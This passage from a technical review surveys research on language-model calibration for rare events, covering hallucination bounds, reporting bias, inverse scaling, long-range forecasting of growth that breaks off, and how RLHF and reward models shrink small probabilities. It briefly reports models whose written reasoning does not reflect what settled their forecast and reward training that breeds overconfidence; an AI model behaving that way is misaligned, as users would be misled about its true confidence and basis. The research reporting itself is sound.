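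Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to facts in training text. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. If 30% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, about 30% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be ones that the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to give that much probability to unseen statements. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. For a training set of n documents, they proved that with 99% probability

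hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where hallucinations are plausible but false statements. The last two terms are small for a large training set and for facts with many false alternatives. The proof makes idealised assumptions, including that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest.

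Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once.

The small probabilities may be right despite these results. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, or 0.27%, but a date drawn from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A model can therefore hallucinate often and still be calibrated on rare outcomes, and training it to hallucinate less may make its calibration worse. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made calibration significantly worse but in some cases halved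 the hallucination rate.

In the same simulations, the calibration error for the lowest-confidence statements shrank toward zero as the share of facts seen only once fell. If real models behave the same way, their calibration at low confidence should depend on how quickly that share falls as the training text grows.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used a classic result to work this out. Suppose that the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−α, so that a lower α means a heavier tail. In m draws, the items that appear exactly once are mostly those with a probability near 1/m. The rank at which the probability has fallen to 1/m grows in proportion to m^(1/α), so the number of items seen once grows at that rate too. Dividing by m gives their share of all draws:

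share seen once ≈ C × m^(1/α − 1)

where C depends only on α. The tail makes an enormous difference to how much extra data helps:

| α | Exponent | Effect of ten times more data | Data needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (heavier tail) | −0.09 | falls by 19% | about 2,000 times more |
| 1.5 (lighter tail) | −0.33 | falls by 54% | 8 times more |

With a heavy tail, new data keep bringing in new rare items, which replace most of those that the model has now seen twice.

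Cao and colleagues then tested whether errors in real models shrink at a similar rate. They measured entropy calibration, which compares how unpredictable a model's generated text is under its own probabilities with the model's average log score on human text. The two should be equal. In base models, the generated text is usually too unpredictable, and the gap grows as the text gets longer. One explanation is that the model occasionally produces a rare token that it is poor at continuing, and the text deteriorates from there.

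The study covered four families of models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers measured α from word frequencies in three datasets, and assumed that the amount of training data grows in proportion to model size. They then fitted the exponent with which the calibration error changes as models get larger, where a more negative number means faster improvement:

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
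|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a tenfold increase in size cut the error by about 26% on ordinary text and 55% on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on ordinary text. The pattern fits the theory, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are few. The developers of three of the four families have not published their training details, so it is unclear whether the newer models improve faster because of their size or because of better data.

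Entropy calibration also concerns the text that a model generates, and a model could have too much entropy there while giving good answers to direct questions about rare events, such as a bank failure. The theory applies best to arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. Many rare events are less arbitrary. An engineer, for example, can learn something about the risk that a dam will fail from the records of other dams. For events of that kind, a model doesn't need to have read about the same case twice, and its errors could shrink much faster than the table suggests.

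### Text frequencies and event frequencies

Even a perfect text predictor might misjudge rare events, because the log score rewards it for matching how often things appear in text. Newspapers report plane crashes at length and ignore nearly all uneventful flights. This reporting bias changes the odds by a simple factor:

odds in text = odds in the world × (reports per occurrence / reports per non-occurrence)

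Suppose that one flight in a million crashes, that each crash leads to 1,000 passages of text, and that one uneventful flight in 1,000 leads to a single passage. A million flights then produce 1,000 passages about a crash and about 1,000 about uneventful flights. A model that matched this text perfectly would give a 50% chance of a crash in a passage about a single flight. More training on the same text would bring the model's estimate closer to 50% rather than to the actual rate of one in a million.

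Reporting bias can make a model's probabilities too high or too low, because text exaggerates how often dramatic events happen and probably understates how often dull ones do, such as a mild side effect that patients don't mention. Text also contains accident statistics and insurance tables. A model that has read them may give a crash rate close to the true one when the question resembles a safety report, and a much higher one when it resembles the opening of a news story. The model's probability for the same event could therefore depend heavily on the wording of the question.

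Some evidence suggests that larger models imitate the faults of their training text more closely. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collects several examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to answer correctly. Larger models also showed more bias about gender, religion and race in sentences where the context left the answer open. The researchers attribute such results to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting mistaken or prejudiced text as much as sound text.

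But the effect depends on how researchers question the model. Kadavath and colleagues found no decline with size on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers, and their largest models were well calibrated on it. Results are less favourable when models state their confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, models of every size needed a stronger correction for overconfidence on TruthfulQA than on ARC, a set of science questions.

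These failures are consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on questions whose answers follow the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a dataset that breaks this condition. Events that get far more or far less coverage than their frequency warrants would break it too.

All of this evidence is indirect, since it measures misconceptions and stereotypes rather than event rates. A direct test would compare a model's probability for an event with the event's frequency in the training text and in the world, and check which frequency larger models come closer to.

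### Hindsight neglect and trends that reverse

Early evidence that larger models do worse on some tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find such tasks. It drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a higher one. The organisers tested the submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations.

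Hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, tests whether a model judges a decision by its odds even after an unlikely result. In one example, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model is asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the game loses him $46.70 on average. Answering yes is the same mistake as calling a 0.1% earthquake forecast wrong because the earthquake happened.

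The prompt contained ten solved examples before this question. Their answers were all correct, but in every example the person either won a good bet or lost a bad one, so a model could get all ten right by looking only at whether the person won. The smallest models scored around 50%, the same as guessing. At around 10^22 operations of training compute, accuracy dropped below chance. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had become good enough to pick up the misleading pattern.

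Then the trend reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the task on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. They also tried adding a further solved example, either with the answer alone or with the reasoning written out. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
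|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Extra example, answer only | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| Extra example with reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

OpenAI's models showed a similar reversal. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks like this contain an easy "distractor" task, here checking whether the person won, alongside the real task of working out the expected value. Small models can do neither, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. They call this explanation speculative, but the bottom row of the table fits it. The 62-billion-parameter model got 91% right once the example showed it how to reason, so it could weigh the odds but often didn't under the original prompt.

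As PaLM models grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Someone who had seen only the two smallest models would have missed the later rise and predicted that the largest would fail badly. Even with that rise, the largest model did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks. The trend also reversed on a task that tested whether models ignore instructions hidden in a piece of text, but there performance improved up to about 10^21 operations and then declined.

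A downward trend is therefore more likely to reverse if larger models can learn a better method, as they did with the bets. McKenzie and colleagues find the trend harder to predict when models err by imitating their training text, because a model that predicts text better may reproduce its faults more faithfully. Errors from reporting bias are of this less hopeful kind. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse forecasts on growing series, but it is less clear which kind of error this is.

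## Forecasting growth that may break off: where more capable models score worse

Early in an epidemic, cases may double every week. A forecaster can be sure that the doubling will stop but not when, and a wrong guess about the timing causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast is. House prices in a boom and consumer prices in a hyperinflation pose the same problem. A regime change is the point at which such a series stops following its earlier pattern.

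Merrill and colleagues found that when language models forecast quantities of this kind far ahead, more capable models score worse. They compared 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo (ECI 114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155), and calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by average CRPS and by ECI. This correlation is +1 if the more capable of two models always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and near 0 if there is no tendency either way.

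### Results from a simulated game

In the first test, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*) had language models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game. They froze each game at turn 60 and gave the models a report of roughly 300 lines, with the history of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies. The models then made forecasts for every 30th turn from turn 90 to turn 270. The games were new, so no model could have read the outcomes in its training text. Misreading the report doesn't explain bad forecasts, because nine of the models were asked for facts from it and made almost no mistakes.

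More capable models forecast quantities better at the nearest horizon, where the correlation between capability and performance was +0.67, but worse at the furthest, where it was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). For yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45. Lee and colleagues found it positive at every horizon, ranging from +0.29 to +0.63.

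The reversal depended on what the models were forecasting. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the game worlds, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48%. At the furthest horizon, the correlation was negative for all four, from −0.46 for treasuries to −0.10 for cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall under the rules of the game, and for the overall score, which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. The correlation for the other three quantities combined was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

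Scoring each quantile separately shows that the problem lies at the upper end of the forecast range. For the four quantities that can decline, the correlation for the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile hardly changed. More capable models raised their 90% quantile to follow the growth, and when the growth broke off, the outcome landed far below it.

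Capability still predicts any single model's score poorly. Among the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an ECI of 147, but o3 had the best average CRPS over all horizons and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst, about twice o3's.

All of the models also did badly at long range. Lee and colleagues divided each CRPS by the width of a fixed range for that quantity (2,000 gold for treasuries, for example). A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range can't score worse than 0.333 if the outcome falls inside it. The nine models averaged 0.134 at the nearest horizon and 0.639 at the furthest. The comparison is rough because some treasuries may have ended above 2,000 gold, but it suggests that the long-range rankings mostly compare forecasts that were worse than an even spread.

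### Simulated epidemics and straight lines

The declining quantities in the game have two things in common: they can grow faster and faster, and the growth can break off. To find out which of these matters, Merrill and colleagues built artificial series. They generated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, in which people move from susceptible (S) to infected (I) to recovered. In a population of N people, the number of new infections per day is

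β × S × I / N

where β is the transmission rate. Cases grow almost exponentially while nearly everyone is susceptible. On a random day between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as bare numbers with no label, and forecast up to 210 days further. The correlation between CRPS performance and capability was −0.62, with an interval from −0.83 to −0.26.

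For comparison, the researchers made series that grow in a straight line, drop suddenly, and then resume growing. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. The +0.61 is from the main text, but one appendix gives +0.52 and another describes the result as null. All three are far from −0.62, so a sudden drop alone isn't enough to make more capable models score worse.

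The straight-line series also differ from the epidemics in that they limit how wrong a forecast can be. If cases grow by 10% a day for 210 days, they multiply by about 490 million, while a straight line that starts at the same pace ends at only about 22 times its starting value. Wrongly extending the exponential therefore produces a far worse score than wrongly extending the line. As a result, the experiment can't separate how much probability the models assign to continued growth from how heavily the CRPS penalizes them when that growth stops.

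Merrill and colleagues didn't test exponential growth that continues, because they expected it to show no effect, but the test would have been useful. Cases turn down in every one of the 50 epidemics, so a forecaster gains nothing by allowing for continued growth. If a tenth of the series kept growing, a calibrated forecaster would need a very high upper tail, which would look much too high in the other nine-tenths. The simulation shows that more capable models give more weight to continued growth, but not whether they give it too much.

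### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The pattern reappeared in four sets of real data when the models saw only the numbers:

| Data | Number of series | How far ahead | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices after 2005 | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
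| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Weekly US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The researchers chose the first three sets because they knew the growth had broken off. This choice is a form of the forecaster's dilemma, and they acknowledge that these sets can't show how often models would fail this way in practice.

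The measles data are better evidence because they cover every season before the vaccine, mild or severe, for each state with enough records and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases. The models saw 12 weeks of counts, starting at the low point in late summer. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64), but the advantage was gone by eight weeks, and they did worse at 16 and 20 weeks.

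Influenza showed no reversal. Merrill and colleagues had specified in advance that the effect required faster-than-linear growth followed by a possible break, and they used influenza to check that the effect wasn't just a feature of disease data. The correlation was +0.14 over 50 regional seasons of modern surveillance data and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951. Neither differs reliably from zero, and the historical figure comes from only seven models. They attribute the absence of a reversal to flu's smaller swings, since even the most explosive historical epidemics had a median overshoot of only about threefold. The result fits their theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that there were no enormous errors for the CRPS to penalize.

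### Telling the model what it is forecasting

People who ask for a forecast usually say what it is about, so results from unlabelled numbers may not apply to ordinary use. Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with different amounts of information in the prompt.

A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, where the correlations stayed at −0.60 and −0.50, but on house prices it weakened the correlation to −0.26. Naming the subject of the data did more, except on hyperinflation, where it made no difference. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city and price index removed the reversal for housing, and naming the subject weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics.

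The COVID-19 and housing improvements are hard to interpret because a model given the country and the date may reproduce the outcome from its training data. The measles test is less exposed to this problem because its prompt described the numbers only as "the trajectory of a communicable disease in a population over time", with no disease, state or year. Adding that description moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks, and neither of the new figures differs significantly from zero. With only 23 models in this comparison, a moderate reversal could still exist. But the best real-world evidence for the effect becomes weak when the prompt describes the data even in general terms.

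Hyperinflation is the exception, and failure to recognise the crisis doesn't explain it. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. The other two answers concerned Indonesia in 1993–97, just before its currency collapsed. In one response about Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but followed the trend anyway, giving median forecasts about seven million times too high.

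The written remark about reform may have had little influence on the number. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana (2026) studied models that had extra training in forecasting. They used probes, simple programs trained to read a model's internal activity, to recover a model's eventual answer and its confidence before it began to reason. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. If general-purpose models work similarly, a model can mention a reversal after its forecast is already largely settled.

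### Coverage improves with capability

A model can have a worse average CRPS without being worse calibrated. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues report coverage, which measures calibration directly, and the coverage results differ from the paper's headline result.

At the furthest horizon in the game, for the four quantities that can decline, coverage of the 90% quantile averaged only 61% across models. For measles at 16 weeks, it averaged 21%. But coverage was higher for more capable models (correlations of +0.53 in the game and +0.54 on measles), which also gave wider ranges, especially in the upper half. By this measure, their upper tails were better calibrated than those of weaker models, but still poorly calibrated.

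The measles figure is also hard to reconcile with part of the paper's explanation. Merrill and colleagues write that raised upper tails improve scores in rare severe outbreaks and worsen them in the more common routine seasons, when cases stay near the median forecast. Yet at 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90% quantile and about 90% were above its median, so the models usually forecast far too few cases. The 90% quantile can have been too high in only about a fifth of the series, so the overshoots that made the averages so bad must have been uncommon and huge.

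Several models, including o4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases on measles, while three Mistral models with ECI values of 128 or 129 scored around 400. An average above 100,000 over 1,339 series means the scores sum to more than 130 million weekly cases, which is about the US population in 1940. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 137, the seventh lowest of the 29 models, so these failures weren't confined to the most capable models.

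A made-up example shows how coverage and the average score can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 seasons all end with 1,000 weekly cases, and two models state these 90% quantiles:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of 800 | 80 seasons | 40 seasons |
| Quantile of 1,200 | 20 seasons | 58 seasons |
| Quantile of 1,000,000 | none | 2 seasons |
| Coverage | 20% | 60% |
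| Average pinball loss | 148 | 2,082 |

The second model is much closer to 90% coverage, but its average loss is 14 times higher, and nearly all of that loss comes from two seasons. Over the other 98 seasons, its average loss is only 85. Rank correlations don't solve this problem because a few terrible forecasts can still decide where a model ranks, although ranking does prevent one terrible model from dominating the comparison between models.

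In the game, overshoots were more common, with only 61% of outcomes falling below the 90% quantile. The models also greatly underestimated the risk of a collapse. Lee and colleagues report that at the two furthest horizons, about half of all treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantile. More capable models did no better, as the correlation between capability and coverage of the 10% quantile was +0.01 across the four quantities.

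In an independent study, *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) also found that coverage is too low but improving. They asked 11 models, including some released after Merrill and colleagues fixed their panel, for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, and let them search older news first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google covered more outcomes than their predecessors. However, GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.1 by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5.1 did better on a score that also accounts for interval width.

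Qin and Andriushchenko also report that coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. That comparison groups questions by their outcomes, so part of the decline may come from the forecaster's dilemma. The study supports the finding that newer models have better coverage, but it doesn't test the reversal because its questions weren't chosen for growth that might break off.

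### Why the Brier score gives the opposite answer

The yes-or-no questions in the game were separate from the quantile questions, so they might have been easier for some unrelated reason. Merrill and colleagues ruled this out by turning the quantile forecasts themselves into yes-or-no forecasts. For each quantity and turn in the game, they used the median outcome as a threshold and calculated the probability of exceeding it under each forecast. Across all horizons, for the quantities that can decline, the correlation with capability was +0.50 on the Brier score and −0.51 on the CRPS, although both scores were computed from the same forecasts.

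They then varied the threshold on the measles data from the 10th percentile of outcomes to the 90th. At 16 weeks, the correlation was positive at every threshold. It was +0.28 at the 10th percentile, peaked at +0.55 at the 60th, and was +0.43 at the 90th. The results at 20 weeks were almost the same.

The two results are compatible because the CRPS adds up errors across thresholds, including thresholds far above anything that happened. If a model's 90% quantile is 1,000,000 cases and the outcome is 1,000, the thresholds in between add at least 9,990 to the CRPS, but the error would be small in a test at 2,000 or 5,000 cases. The reversal on measles therefore almost certainly comes from thresholds above the 90th percentile of outcomes, and much of it from values that no state approached.

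Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail. Their results suggest that Brier scores would reveal the problem only at thresholds beyond nearly every outcome in the data, since the 90th percentile wasn't high enough.

A health department that opens an extra ward if cases are likely to pass 2,000 needs a good estimate of that probability, and on this evidence it should prefer the more capable model. But a department that orders vaccine in proportion to the expected number of cases could use up its budget on a single forecast that gives a 10% chance of a million cases, because that chance adds 100,000 to the expected number.

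### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Wild overshooting is a familiar fault of forecasting methods that extend exponential growth, and epidemiologists saw it in their own models before it appeared in language models. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) computes the CRPS on the logarithm of case numbers because epidemic models often produce extreme outliers while cases are growing exponentially.

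Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, explain why the ordinary scale treats errors unevenly. Suppose that a forecaster gets the average growth rate wrong by ε per day, and the forecast is for t days ahead. For a single-number forecast,

error if the rate is too high / error if the rate is too low = e^(εt)

If a forecast's growth rate is off by 0.02 per day over 210 days, the score penalizes an overestimate 67 times as heavily as an equal underestimate. On a logarithmic scale, the penalty for both is the daily error multiplied by the number of days. The score remains proper as long as the researchers take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the finished score would reward overconfidence.

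Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales using forecasts from seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions for 32 locations. On the ordinary scale, much of the total penalty came from forecasts that kept rising after cases had peaked. On the log scale, those errors counted for less and missed upswings counted for more. Switching scales changed the models' order, although the hub's combined forecast ranked first on both. Rankings on individual forecasts hardly moved, so the change came mainly from how much each forecast contributed to the average. The researchers also removed some absurd forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, because those forecasts had so much influence on the results.

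In the made-up measles example, the log scale reverses the ranking. The second model's average loss is 0.10 and the first model's is 0.16, because an overshoot by a factor of 1,000 still counts against a model but no longer outweighs everything else. Merrill and colleagues compared models on the ordinary scale. For hyperinflation they divided the scores by the scale of each series, which stops series with large numbers from dominating but does not compress a million-fold overshoot as a log scale would. Rescoring the existing forecasts on a log scale would take little work and would show how much of the reversal comes from a few extreme cases.

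They argue that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure and shouldn't be adjusted away. Bosse and colleagues see merit on both sides. The ordinary scale gives most weight to places and times with the most cases, which is often where forecasts matter most. The log scale becomes unreliable near zero, where a forecast of 10 cases instead of 1 counts as a serious error. Many of the simulated epidemics may end close to zero, so rescoring them on the log scale could exaggerate small errors.

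The housing results suggest that the reversal wouldn't disappear entirely. House prices can't rise a thousandfold in three years, and a forecast that they would double by the end of 2008 would have been too high by a factor of about four even in the worst-hit cities. Absurd forecasts therefore aren't needed to explain the scores, yet the housing correlation was the strongest of all, at −0.67. However, the 19 metropolitan areas went through the same national crash, so they are closer to one observation than to 19.

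### Sample size and newer models

The confidence intervals for the game and for measles barely exclude zero, and the 29 models include many close relatives, such as three sizes of GPT-5. Merrill and colleagues tested in several ways whether this mattered. Choosing the most capable model from each of 16 release families gave stronger correlations, −0.68 in the game and −0.53 on measles. The sign also stayed negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per family. Among OpenAI's ten models alone, the correlation in the game was −0.80. The measles result is more fragile, since leaving out the three Mistral models weakens the correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which is not significant.

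None of these checks accounts for chance in the choice of questions. The confidence intervals come from resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, and Lee and colleagues report that the 330 quantity questions at each horizon come from only 11 game worlds. Civilisations in the same game share its wars and collapses. A different set of 11 games could give a noticeably different correlation at the furthest horizon, and the published interval doesn't reflect that. This is less of a problem for the measles data, which cover 35 seasons.

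Comparisons based on the ECI also can't show which change to the models raised their upper tails. To find that out, the researchers ran a separate experiment on four versions of Llama-3.1.

No independent group appears to have repeated the study, and the most capable model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer at the frontier. Merrill and colleagues distinguish their result from the tasks that McKenzie and colleagues collected, where larger models fell for misleading patterns, and they stress that the decline had not reversed even among the most capable models they tested. But the decline on hindsight neglect had not reversed either until researchers tested a larger model. A better model could learn to give continued growth a small probability without forecasting an absurd number for that outcome, and the improving coverage suggests that this would be a smaller step than the headline correlation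 implies.

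## What post-training does to small probabilities

Developers post-train nearly every language model before releasing it, so some of the poor scores of capable models may come from post-training rather than size. Theory predicts how post-training should change a probability, and several experiments have tested the same model before and after this step.

### How reinforcement learning reweights answers

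In RLHF, the developer uses people's preferences to train a reward model, a second program that scores any reply by how much people would like it. The language model then learns to write replies that score well. The training also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, because otherwise its language tends to degrade.

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes reply y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The training tries to maximise

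Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible replies and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training multiplies each reply's probability by the exponential of its reward, so replies that raters like gain probability and all others lose it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this as redistributing probability within the distribution that the model learned from text.

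If only two answers are possible, the odds of "Yes" change by a simple factor:

odds after = odds before × e^((r(Yes) − r(No))/β)

Suppose a calibrated base model gives a 2% chance that a bank will fail, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 0.98 for "No" and 0.02 for "Yes". If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.25, training shrinks the odds of "Yes" by a factor of 47, and the 2% becomes about 0.04%. If β is 0.1, the 2% becomes about one in 700,000. The reward contains no bias or error, but training still shrinks the probability because it favors the likelier answer, which for a rare event is almost always "No".

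Rewards may also be higher for answers that were already more plausible. If the reward is β times the logarithm of π₀(y), training to the optimum squares the odds. That lowers a probability of 40% only to 31%, but it lowers 2% to 0.04%. Real training may stop before reaching the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

The formula describes how likely a model is to write a given reply, which is what token probabilities measure. It doesn't apply directly to probabilities that the model states in its reply. If the model answers "2%", training changes how often it writes "2%" instead of "1%" or "5%", and the direction of that change depends on which number earns more reward.

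### Reward models and confident answers

Reward models tend to score a reply higher simply because it expresses more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of replies in which one was better. They then compared two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 out of ten and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy the higher reward, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair.

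Leng and colleagues then trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. This training raised expected calibration error, although accuracy generally improved. Calibration error fell when they adjusted the reward model to favour high confidence only on good replies. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, it was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO. The adjusted training also used prompts that asked for a confidence score, but adding those prompts without changing the reward model didn't work as well, so the bias in the reward was a cause of the overconfidence.

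*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how one reward model scored answers with different phrasing. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with emphatic phrases 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86. The reward model therefore heavily penalised hedging, which an honest answer about a rare event usually needs, as in "probably not, but there is a small chance".

These results concern confidence in an answer, and high confidence that an event won't happen implies a low probability for the event. A reward model that gives higher scores to more confident answers would score "No, and I am 99% sure" above "No, and I am 90% sure", which pushes the event's implied probability down. If the question asks for the probability of the event itself, a reward model that simply gives higher scores to higher numbers would push it up. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger in forecasting.

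### Calibration before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and compared the probability on each of the four options with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the base model but much less well after post-training, which, in the report's words, "hurts calibration significantly". Both versions did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so the loss of calibration doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

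The charts include the probabilities of unlikely options as well as the most likely one. But one option in four is correct on such a test, so a correct option is not a rare event. A scale from 0 to 100% is also too coarse to show whether options given a probability of 0.1% should have been given 1%.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found similar miscalibration in an RLHF model. They largely corrected it on several different tests by raising the temperature to the same value, T = 2.5. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of every probability by T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

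If that repair were exact for a two-way question, RLHF must have raised the odds to the power 2.5. The effect on small probabilities would have been enormous:

| Calibrated probability | After squaring the odds | After raising the odds to the power 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 27% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.006% |

Temperature scaling is least reliable for small probabilities. Suppose post-training raised the odds to the power 3 for some kind of question, and the developer corrects with T = 2.5. A probability that should be 40% comes out at 38%, which would look fine on a calibration chart, but one that should be 2% comes out at 0.9%, less than half the correct value.

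A temperature can undo only some kinds of distortion. If raters like reassuring answers, RLHF might cut the odds of every bad outcome by the same factor. A factor of 49 would turn 2% into 0.04% and 50% into 2%. Raising the temperature moves probabilities toward 50% but never past it, and a temperature that restored the original 2% would leave the original 50% much too low. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that a temperature can't fix. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and they improved calibration by predicting a separate temperature for each token.

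The same concern appears in the title of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Merrill and colleagues list it among earlier examples of inverse scaling. However, a model that makes more mistakes can remain calibrated if its confidence falls to match, so lower reliability doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration.

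Much recent post-training replaces human preferences with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as in the bank example. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that models became more confident during this training and their overconfidence got worse, as the formula would suggest. Their calibration error on mathematics problems was already above 0.3 before this training.

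Post-trained models also seem more sensitive to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers changed more with the wording. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related result, that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A post-trained model could give quite different probabilities for the same rare event, depending on the wording of the question.

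### Risk scores for real people

Forecasts of uncertain outcomes are a harder test of post-training than exam questions, because the best probability is often far from both 0% and 100%.

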